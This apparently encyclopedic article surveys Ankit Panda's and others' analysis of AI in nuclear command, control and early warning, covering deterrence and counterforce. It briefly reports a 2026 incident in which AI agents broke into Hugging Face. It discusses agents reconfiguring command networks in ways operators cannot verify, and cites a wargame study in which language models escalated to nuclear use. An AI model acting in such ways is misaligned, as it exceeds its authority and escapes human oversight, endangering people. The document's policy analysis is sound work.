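# Ankit Panda on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and control and strategic stability

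## Ankit Panda's work, the basics of nuclear command, and the comparison of AI with the bomb

Ankit Panda is a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Panda has long studied deterrence, missiles and Asia's nuclear arsenals, and in 2026 also wrote repeatedly about how far artificial intelligence resembles the bomb and what it might do inside or near the systems that control nuclear weapons. Leaders using those systems have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real, so software that speeds up or muddles that judgment could matter a great deal.

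### Career and books

Panda is the Stanton Senior Fellow in Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program and a research affiliate at the Center for Nuclear Security Policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before joining Carnegie, Panda was an editor at *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asia-Pacific politics.

Panda's *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* (Hurst, 2020) examines North Korea's nuclear forces, and *The New Nuclear Age* (Polity, 2025) covers nuclear weapons more broadly. Panda was the guest on the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Why We All Need to Care About Nukes Again*, which describes the new nuclear age as one of growing arsenals, weakening arms control and rising tension, complicated by AI and other technologies. Panda also writes the Substack newsletter *Nukesletter* and hosts two podcasts, *Asia Geopolitics* and *Thinking the Unthinkable*. The defense publication *War on the Rocks*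 releases the second every two weeks.

Most of what Panda has published on AI is in the newsletter, the podcasts and short workshop papers. The main exception is an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2026. The articles listed on Panda's website from that summer dealt with North Korea, Iran, American power and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Panda called one newsletter post "thinking-in-progress" and asked readers for comments, so the AI writings are best read as working positions.

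### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the easiest to describe because so much information about it is public.

If an adversary fired intercontinental missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors within about a minute. Ground radars would detect the missiles some minutes later, as they came over the horizon. The radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. Early warning consists of these sensors and the analysis that turns their signals into a report for leaders. Duty crews would have a few minutes to judge whether the attack was real and how large it was.

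If a warning of attack appears real, an emergency call connects the president with senior commanders, who describe the attack and the prepared options for a response. The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, after reading out a code to prove identity. A command center then converts the order into a short coded broadcast, called an Emergency Action Message, and sends it to crews in silos, submarines and bombers. The crews check the message against codes they already hold, then launch. Incoming warheads take about half an hour to arrive, or less if a submarine fired them from nearby. Detection and assessment take up part of that time, so the president may have ten minutes or less to decide.

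AI could be used at almost any point in this chain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable held that February, where participants listed possible uses including monitoring, advising leaders, routing messages and directing forces. They thought the risk varied enormously between uses.

How much the ten minutes matter depends on what would survive the attack. A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. The usual example is missile submarines hidden at sea. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) describes how military planners since the late 1950s have kept considering a strike that would cripple the other side's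 arsenal, even though near-certain retaliation deters a large attack.

A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can adopt two dangerous policies, launch on warning and pre-delegation. Under launch on warning, it fires after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, so a false alarm could lead it to launch. Under pre-delegation, it authorizes subordinates in advance to launch if the leadership is killed or cut off. This guards against a strike on the capital, but it leaves the decision to officers who may know little about the wider war.

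Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. Secure second-strike forces support it because a first strike gains nothing if it cannot disarm the enemy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

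Panda (2026), in *‘Self-Healing’ Nuclear Command and Control Systems and AI Agents*, takes from Cold War strategists the idea that leaders fear losing control once nuclear weapons are used. The fear restrains them, because even a limited strike might set off an all-out exchange that nobody can stop. It also pushes them toward launch on warning and pre-delegation, because command systems have always been expected to deteriorate as a war goes on. A technology that eased the fear could therefore remove both a reason for those postures and a reason for restraint.

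### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

People who build and promote AI often draw on nuclear history. According to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, a podcast episode featuring Panda, President Trump and the US Department of Energy have repeatedly called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0." AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, as a model for governing AI.

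Panda examined the comparison in an essay for the February roundtable, *What to Learn—and Not Learn—from the Nuclear Age*, which the federation printed after its summary of the discussion. The essay is Panda's own work, while the findings in the summary are the participants'. Panda credits some of the essay's ideas to *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, which Iskander Rehman wrote for the Modern War Institute in November 2025.

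The essay's most concrete objection concerns compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. Proposals for AI treaties often treat compute the way nuclear controls treat fissile material. Panda replies that fissile material is unusually easy to control. Governments could never have kept the physics of the bomb secret for long, but a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Panda counts only two suitable isotopes, though uranium-233 would also work. Inspectors also know from physics roughly how much material is dangerous. The IAEA sets its "significant quantity" at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and its inspectors try to account for all the relevant material in a country.

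Nobody can draw such a line for compute with similar confidence, because what a model can do also depends on its data, training methods, architecture and alignment (how well its behavior matches what its designers intend). Eight kilograms of plutonium is still enough for a bomb, as it was in 1945, but better training methods can keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Panda adds that private firms design, make and distribute the chips, while states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs. Regulating compute can still be useful because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But a cap on compute would need frequent revision, and a country could build something dangerous while fully complying with it.

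Timing is another weak point in the analogy. In March 1945 more than 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed more than 100,000 people. Five months later (the essay says three) one aircraft with one bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and the White House announced the attack to the world. Panda suggests that AI may have no "Hiroshima moment". AI systems would improve gradually as companies and armed forces adopted them, and their effects would spread over a longer period, as happened with electricity, aviation and computer networks.

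Even the bomb's spread was less clear than the Hiroshima story implies. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts still disagreed over whether they came from a weapon or an accident. Panda notes that President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviets had the bomb well after that. He concludes that a decisive AI breakthrough, if one comes, might also go unrecognized for a while. This fits a little awkwardly with the electricity comparison, which involves no decisive breakthrough, but Panda offers both as possibilities and does not choose between them. Either would be awkward for governments. Hiroshima focused their attention, and the United Nations had an atomic energy commission within six months. A slow or disputed arrival would give governments more time to prepare, but they would have less reason to act quickly.

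Panda also uses nuclear history to argue that technical safeguards are not enough. In Panda's account, the worst moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, came more from misperception, poor communication, bad incentives and organizational failure than from the bomb itself. This describes how the Cuban crisis nearly got out of hand much better than how it began, since it began over nuclear missiles. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American U-2 on an air-sampling flight strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. By the same reasoning, a well-aligned AI model could still contribute to a disaster if the organization using it had rushed its testing or misunderstood its output. Alongside work on alignment, Panda wants attention to safety culture and to the reliability of the people who work with these systems, but expects competitive pressure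 to make this hard.

The essay ends with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Panda admires but doubts anyone can copy. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, under inspection. The states that had tested a weapon before 1967 agree to work toward disarmament. The results have been better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy worried about a world of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine.

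An AI treaty would need terms that suited the countries with the most advanced systems, those close behind, and those far behind. Panda calls this "a tall task" and gives a treaty to cap compute as an example. The peaceful part of the NPT's bargain would also be much harder to offer safely with AI. A supplier can sell a country reactor fuel that is useless in a bomb without further enrichment. A general-purpose AI model has no such low-grade version, because the ability that makes it valuable to a hospital or a software company may be the same one that worries a defense ministry.

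### What survives of the analogy

Panda returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, in an essay with Christopher LaRoche, a Stanton Fellow at Carnegie and a professor at Central European University. Panda describes the essay as about "the trouble with the AI-nuclear analogy." In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an October episode of Panda's podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. The events of 1946 lend this argument some support. That year the United States offered the United Nations a plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed, but a domestic law passed the same year put the American program under lasting civilian control.

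Panda makes an exception for verification, which means checking whether others keep their promises. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a companion to the *Foreign Affairs* essay written with James McKeon, calls the analogy "troubled" but finds it a useful guide here. Panda and McKeon complain that AI thinkers confuse two different jobs. IAEA inspectors work inside a country and check that a civilian program has not diverted material to weapons. Arms control verification works between rivals, who must each judge whether the other is keeping to agreed limits. It can involve intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or a network of remote sensors, as under the nuclear test ban treaty. A call for "an IAEA for AI" therefore doesn't explain how Washington and Beijing would check on each other. Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear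 verification more than technology has, and they expect the same with AI. They still want the technical work done now, so that it is ready if the politics change.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also holds that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Others think the comparison is the best one available. In *Foreign Policy*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argues that people are too quick to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution or electrification, and should compare it with nuclear weapons instead. Chakravorti cites the systemic risks, the need for coordination, and early years marked by brinkmanship, speculation and inadequate institutions.

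Chakravorti's comparison comes close to contradicting Panda, who thinks electricity may be the better guide, but the two are largely comparing different things. Panda uses electricity to describe how fast AI's effects spread, while Chakravorti uses the bomb to describe how governments behave when a powerful technology develops faster than their institutions can adapt. AI could spread like electricity and still provoke an arms race. They do disagree about what to do next. If AI's worst risks build up gradually, governments have time to learn from mistakes and adjust ordinary domestic regulation. If a few rivals could bring on a catastrophe within years, early coordination between them matters more, and Chakravorti has the stronger case. Panda's objections to compute caps and to an AI version of the NPT hold either way, because they concern whether those measures would work.

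### How Panda's view of AI risk changed

In the November 2026 newsletter post, Panda describes a change in how Panda saw the risks over "the last year or so." Panda marks the change by the AI company Anthropic's release of its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025 and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For a fuller account, Panda refers readers to a podcast interview with Matthew Gault of the technology news site *404 Media*. Panda says the interview explains a growing concern with the "under-addressed risks" of agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. The interview also covers AI and the "delicate balance of terror," a phrase that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter made famous in 1959 when he argued that a secure second-strike force is hard to maintain.

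The dated writings show the same shift in Panda's concern, from what AI resembles to what particular systems might do. The topics of Panda's March appearance on Angry Planet, produced by Gault (2026), included the Manhattan Project, silicon as fissile material, and what an AI version of the NPT might look like. By September Panda was writing about AI systems that could pay for their own operation and help start a nuclear war, and called this a plausible near-term problem. In November Panda wrote about agents inside NC3 itself. Panda remained unconvinced by the nuclear analogy throughout.

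Panda's experience as a user changed over the same months. In *One Nuclear Policy Thinker's Approach to AI Use*, Panda (2026) recalls finding language models fun but mostly not very useful until Opus 4.5. By December 2026 Panda was using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models every day and running about 40 research agents from an old laptop. Panda writes there about usefulness and does not say that working with agents made them seem more dangerous, though the shared starting point suggests a connection. Panda remains wary of the models despite using them heavily. Because they tend to be overconfident, Panda recommends instructing them to state their confidence beside each claim, as an intelligence analyst would.

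## Human control of launch decisions and AI in early warning

Nearly everyone who writes about AI and nuclear weapons agrees that a person should decide whether to launch them. This rule is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must make or approve a decision before a machine carries it out. The agreement leaves open how much AI may influence that decision, because a government can follow the rule at launch while software shapes everything the person knows.

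### What Panda has said about launch decisions

It is hard to find a direct statement by Panda on who or what may authorize a launch. His essay for the February roundtable deals with organizations and personnel and does not discuss launch authority. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), in its description of *The New Nuclear Age*, lists AI among the technologies that complicate the search for stability, but that is a separate issue from launch authority.

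Panda comes closest to addressing AI control of launch decisions in a November 2026 newsletter post on "self-healing" nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This is Panda's term for a command network, not yet built, that AI agents would reconfigure during a crisis or nuclear war. Panda calls it a "bad idea" and hopes that the conservatism of nuclear organizations will stop them from rushing into it. The agents would keep leaders connected to their forces, and the leaders would still decide whether to fire. Panda would presumably object even more to an AI that gave the order, but this is an inference from Panda's position on self-healing NC3.

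After the roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists proposed outright that the United States should keep insisting that AI may not exercise launch authority, and should tightly limit decision-support software. It offered these proposals for discussion and did not claim that any participant endorsed them.

The proposal touches on three jobs AI could do. AI could authorize a launch, either by giving the order or by triggering a system that does. It could advise a leader by drafting options or predicting an enemy's response. It could also process warning data by sorting satellite and radar signals and choosing what to show the duty crew.

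Hardly anyone in government defends letting AI make launch decisions. On a July 2026 Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating said several former heads of US Strategic Command were adamant about keeping a human in the loop. Keating thought the launch order "isn't really the issue", because AI is already moving into threat identification and decision support. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information.

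According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, U.S. Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will speed up decisions and help orders get through. They say people will always be in the loop, or at least "on" it. Being on the loop is a weaker safeguard because the machine acts unless its supervisor intervenes, and a supervisor with only a few minutes to decide may not.

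### The premises of the case for human control

The case starts from a lack of data, because machine-learning systems learn from examples and no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. Developers can use records of missile tests and false alarms, and they can simulate attacks, but simulations depend on their designers' guesses about what an enemy would do.

The next premise is that AI often fails in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, regards some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. Participants at the February roundtable called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. In a nuclear attack, some sensors would probably be damaged and the enemy would be trying to deceive the rest, so a warning system would face the conditions least like its training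 when its accuracy mattered most.

Panda makes points similar to both premises but does not use them to argue for a human veto. In the November post, he mentions system failures "under previously unobserved conditions" as one way leaders could lose control after the first nuclear use, but he is describing command systems in general, with or without AI. He also warns that operators might be unable to verify what AI agents had done to the network.

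Two further premises are that a person can doubt an alarm, using information that the sensors don't provide, and that delay can prevent a war by leaving time for more evidence or a telephone call. Panda has not clearly argued for either in print. A roundtable panelist made the point about delay, saying that slow human channels between rival governments can help to calm a crisis. But delay is risky for a government that fears losing its retaliatory forces while it waits.

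A human check is valuable because people are likely to make different mistakes from the machine, so one may catch the other's. This is true even if people are no better judges than machines. Presidents, like machines, have no experience of a nuclear exchange, and frightened people with ten minutes to think make bad decisions. The check loses most of its value if people simply repeat what the machine tells them.

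### The false alarm of September 1983

The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. Relations with Washington were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more.

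Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report to his superiors, who would alert the leadership. He could not launch anything himself. As Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains, he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He told headquarters that it had malfunctioned. Ground radars later detected nothing, and no missiles arrived. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile in flight.

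Oko used conventional software, so its failure is weak evidence of how often modern machine learning would fail. It does show that an automated warning system can go badly wrong when the sun, clouds and satellite line up in a way its designers did not expect. An AI model trained on years of data on sunlight reflecting off clouds might well have rejected the alarm.

The evidence that a person can doubt an alarm is much stronger. Petrov's best reason for doubt, the small number of missiles, came from thinking about how a country would start a nuclear war, which the satellite signal could not have provided. But the doubt depended heavily on who was on duty. According to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Petrov was the only officer at that station with a civilian education and believed that most of his colleagues would have started a war. That may overstate the danger, since his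 report had to go through other people before any launch order. Still, an officer who trusted the screen would have reported a confirmed attack to the leadership, who would have had very little time to decide. A current language model could also flag five missiles as an implausible attack, so this kind of reasoning is no longer unique to people.

The most important fact about Petrov for today's debate is that he worked in early warning, several steps before any decision to launch. A government could replace an officer in that role with software and still truthfully say that a human controls its nuclear weapons.

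### When the person depends on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is good reason to question it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists it among the hazards of AI in this field, along with invented outputs and software that attackers could exploit. The problem is older than AI. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, accepted the classification.

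More reliable software could make the bias worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, that the warning system would never miss one, and that it gives a serious false alarm once every ten years. About one alarm in a hundred would then be real. If AI cut the false alarms tenfold, that would be a great improvement, yet ten alarms in every eleven would still be false. A crew that had watched the software perform well for years could easily forget this. (In a severe crisis the chance of a real attack is higher, and an alarm deserves more weight.)

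Even if the crew is properly skeptical, software may have selected, combined and ranked the information before it reaches a leader, and nobody can question a signal that the software left out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, interviewed 32 experts for a study of this problem (NTI 2025). The study grew out of a concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" when new technology undermines the information people decide on. If a single AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in the model could produce two false reports that seem to confirm each other, removing the benefit of two independent kinds of sensor.

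There is still a good case for using AI in early warning. Chatham House points out that a model can recognize patterns faster than a person, which can give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Whether they would use the time that way depends on policy. Lin recommends judging AI's risks within a country's broader nuclear posture, which matters for early warning because a false alarm is most dangerous to a state that plans to launch on warning.

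### Vetting the people who work with AI

Panda's most specific proposal on the human side concerns the Personnel Reliability Program, which the United States uses to vet people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and medical staff look for problems such as drug abuse or mental instability, and they keep checking after a person is certified. In the roundtable essay, Panda argues that the program will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command, and that the people who operate, maintain and monitor these systems should be reliable and capable. Panda cites public reports that some people's behavior has changed after interacting with AI.

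A wider program could plausibly help by covering engineers and contractors who never touch a weapon but maintain a model that warns of attack. It could also look for officers who have become unhealthily attached to a chatbot, a problem the older checks were not designed to find. Panda acknowledges that the program has had lapses. In 2014, for example, the US Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests.

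Vetting would do much less about automation bias, which affects sober, stable and loyal people too and depends on how they behave with a particular machine under pressure. The federation's proposal to test the whole team of people and AI in realistic conditions addresses this bias more directly. Commanders could run drills in which the software gives a wrong answer with a high confidence rating, and measure how often crews notice. A program that rewarded only obedience to procedure might have screened out the independence that mattered in Petrov's case in 1983, so Panda's "capable" needs to include a willingness to disbelieve what the screen shows.

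### Language models in simulated crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. Angry Planet listed it in the notes to Panda's March interview, without giving Panda's opinion of it. In the study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, each model played a national leader and received intelligence assessments, a chain of command and a range of ways to escalate. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

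The best-known result is that at least one player used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games (20 of 21). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports this figure as how often the models "reached for the nuclear trigger", which is easy to misread as the share of turns on which they chose nuclear use. All-out attacks on cities were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

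These results give a leader good reason not to assume that a model will advise caution, especially when time is short. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford, similarly told Politico that models seem to understand escalation better than de-escalation. Futurism quotes Schneider as saying, "We don't really know why that is."

The study is weaker evidence about what would happen in a real command center. The models made the decisions themselves instead of advising people, and there were no human players for comparison. There were only 21 games, no lives were at stake, and a model may treat a simulation as a game to win. Newer models have also surpassed all three. An experiment closer to the real danger would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and see whether their choices changed. AI Frontiers argues that the fear of AI launching weapons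 has distracted people from more realistic threats. AI's influence over human decisions may well be one of them.

### The argument that automation makes threats believable

Human control has a strategic drawback, because the person in charge of a launch can decide not to fire. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains how a state might exploit this. If two countries can each destroy the other even after being attacked, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so the target has reason to think it a bluff. A strong norm against using nuclear weapons adds to the doubt. A leader who handed the decision to a machine would give up the chance to back down, which would make the threat more believable.

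Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with members of the British parliament and the general public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that states may be tempted to build such systems, but they do not advocate doing so and call the systems "incredibly dangerous".

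The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. It was deployed to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. It would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it lost contact with the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level official. It combined automation with pre-delegation but kept a human in the loop. Schwartz and Horowitz regard it as essentially defensive, and cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build its own version. The new worry is that a state could use a similar system to protect an invasion.

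The experiment shows that the logic persuades people who accept its premise. In a real crisis, Russia would first have to convince NATO that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off. NATO would know that Russia had good reason to keep a secret override. Russia would find it hard to prove there was none, and Lin lists verification among the main difficulties in any international agreement on nuclear AI. The machine would also have to recognize whether NATO had intervened. A mistake like the one in 1983 could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent, because nobody in Petrov's position would be able to stop it.

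Panda discussed the article with Schwartz and Horowitz in August, in the episode *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026). They explored the logic of automation and what it could mean for the United States and its adversaries, but the published episode notes record no reply by Panda. Panda's November post says that deterrence works partly through the fear of losing control, which is close to the article's mechanism of using automation to create that fear deliberately. Panda's emphasis on untested failures and rushed deployment suggests that the risks of automation would be too great, though Panda has not presented this as an answer to Schwartz and Horowitz.

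### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is political and has no means of verification. It covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention early warning or advice. Three weeks later, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) addressed the wider risks of AI in nuclear command.

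An earlier American commitment was broader than the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes, the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" can cover the warning and advice that the Lima statement leaves out. However, the commitment does not specify how much of that person's information may come from AI.

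In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section names three: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". It carries no penalty. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for autonomous nuclear launch, but it did not pass in that Congress.

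Analysts have continued to cite the Lima statement since Biden left office. In War on the Rocks in June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called it "a valuable first step" and said much work remained. A senior Trump administration official told Politico that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons. In the same story, Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, said that as far as the federation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command. Both statements can be right, because supporting human control over the launch decision does not settle how much AI may do before that decision.

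## Second-strike forces, AI-enabled counterforce and US–China stability

AI could weaken a government's confidence in its second-strike force by helping an enemy find and destroy hidden missiles and submarines. Panda has discussed this danger only briefly, mostly in work on broader subjects, and others have made the detailed arguments.

### What Panda has written

According to *The wages of a nuclear war*, Christopher Harding's review of *The New Nuclear Age* in Engelsberg Ideas, Panda thinks AI is more likely to cause trouble by making an enemy's nuclear weapons easier to track than by being used in launch decisions. The book discusses the "transparent seas" problem, in which a breakthrough lets an enemy see a country's missile submarines. That country might respond by building more weapons of more kinds. Worse, if Kim Jong Un learned that American or South Korean technology was tracking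 his missiles, or was about to cut him off from them, he might fire them while he still could.

Panda calls cyberattacks on nuclear forces "old wine in a new bottle" (quoted in Mark S. Bell's 2026 review of *The New Nuclear Age*). Their purpose is counterforce, which American planners were already pursuing early in the Cold War. The description fits AI surveillance just as well, though Panda used it about cyber operations.

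Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, look at the problem from the American side. In their only sentence on AI, they say that China's use of advanced AI in surveillance may threaten American nuclear forces, especially submarines, or at least appear to. The appearance alone could do harm, because planners who fear for their submarines will ask for more weapons whether or not anyone can find the submarines. Acton and Panda also say that new technology in general may endanger American command systems even more than the weapons, and may make American counterforce more effective.

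### How an attacker would find and destroy hidden weapons

Accurate missiles could destroy many missile silos without AI, because silos do not move. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder targets because the attacker has to know where they are when the weapon arrives. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that both might become vulnerable to detection and that the loss of a secure retaliatory force could create dangerous pressure to escalate.

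An attacker trying to destroy a mobile launcher would first collect images and signals. Optical satellites photograph roads and bases, radar satellites produce images through cloud and darkness, and antennas pick up radio traffic. AI can suggest where to point these sensors, but it can't supply images of places that no satellite observed.

AI probably helps most with the next step, detection. Software can search far more imagery than analysts can and compare it with intercepted signals. But it has to be extremely accurate, because China has several million heavy trucks. A program that mistook one in ten thousand of them for a missile launcher would produce hundreds of false targets.

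The attacker then has to follow each real launcher through tunnels, under bridges and beneath camouflage netting. A model that had learned a unit's habits might predict where the unit would come out. War on the Rocks describes AI that alerts commanders to suspicious launcher movements and searches large amounts of intelligence for patterns, some of which an enemy may have planted.

A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 20 kilometers during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. A good prediction of its route or a weapon that can receive new coordinates in flight would help the attacker, but basing missiles or aircraft nearby would probably help more than either. After the strike, the attacker has to assess the damage quickly enough to fire again at whatever survived. AI can compare pictures taken before and after, but a burned decoy may look much like a burned launcher.

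American forces already use AI for several of these steps against conventional targets. According to Defense One (2026), the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, generates targets from public and classified information, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. Nuclear missile crews are much harder to target because they expect a search and train to hide.

Submarines are even harder to find. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at Carnegie, explained why in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is little use against a submerged submarine. Navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and only low-frequency sound travels far through a noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI might combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that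 respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar that might pick up faint wakes. But to watch a whole ocean, a navy would need an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, some of them in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A simple calculation, not Panda's, illustrates how effective the attacker would have to be. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 5 launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

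With a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, an average of 1 survives, and the chance that none survive rises to about 37%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about 99.9% per launcher. Even 95% per launcher is demanding, because it covers the whole sequence from finding a launcher to destroying it. If the sequence has five steps and each works 99% of the time, all five work about 95% of the time.

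An attacker with good missile defenses might not need to destroy every launcher. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that two or fewer survive is about 92%, and the attacker might hope to shoot down the missiles those survivors fire. That hope would be reckless, because a single missile that got through could destroy a city.

The calculation also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is unlikely in a real war. Suppose the attacker also has a 20% chance of disabling the defender's command network, so surviving crews never receive an order. The chance of no retaliation then rises from 0.6% to about 20%, even though 5 launchers still survive on average. This gives some support to Acton and Panda's concern about command systems. A defender might respond with pre-delegation, despite its risks.

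Shared failures can also ruin an attack. In an extreme case, every strike depends on one AI model, which has a 95% chance of being right about all 100 launchers and a 5% chance of being wrong about all of them. The average number of survivors is still 5, but the attacker destroys every launcher 95% of the time and faces retaliation from all 100 the other 5% of the time. A defender who learned how to fool the model could make failure much more likely, and the attacker might not find out until after launching.

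### Whether deterrence would survive AI

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they describe three ways to defeat a second-strike force: destroy all of it, disable the command network that would order it to fire, or build defenses good enough to stop what remains. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable while the other side has time to respond. A navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Launcher crews can use decoys and tunnels, move at night, or attack the satellites overhead.

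Their case rests largely on an attacker's need to find every weapon at once. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could deny an attacker any meaningful victory. Chinese submarines carry far fewer, though still enough to destroy several cities. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A good president would ask how anyone had tested the system, and nothing short of war would be a satisfactory test.

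Cold War history is partial evidence against their view. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods could recur. Lalwani adds that a very fast AI takeoff "could really change the calculus".

Pimpale's opposing case depends on that kind of speed. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then build counterforce systems quickly and cheaply, while a country with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he adds that more precise missiles could kill fewer people and so make a first strike easier to accept politically,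 and that better defenses would let the attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. The point about defenses is a serious reply to the claim that an attacker must find every weapon.

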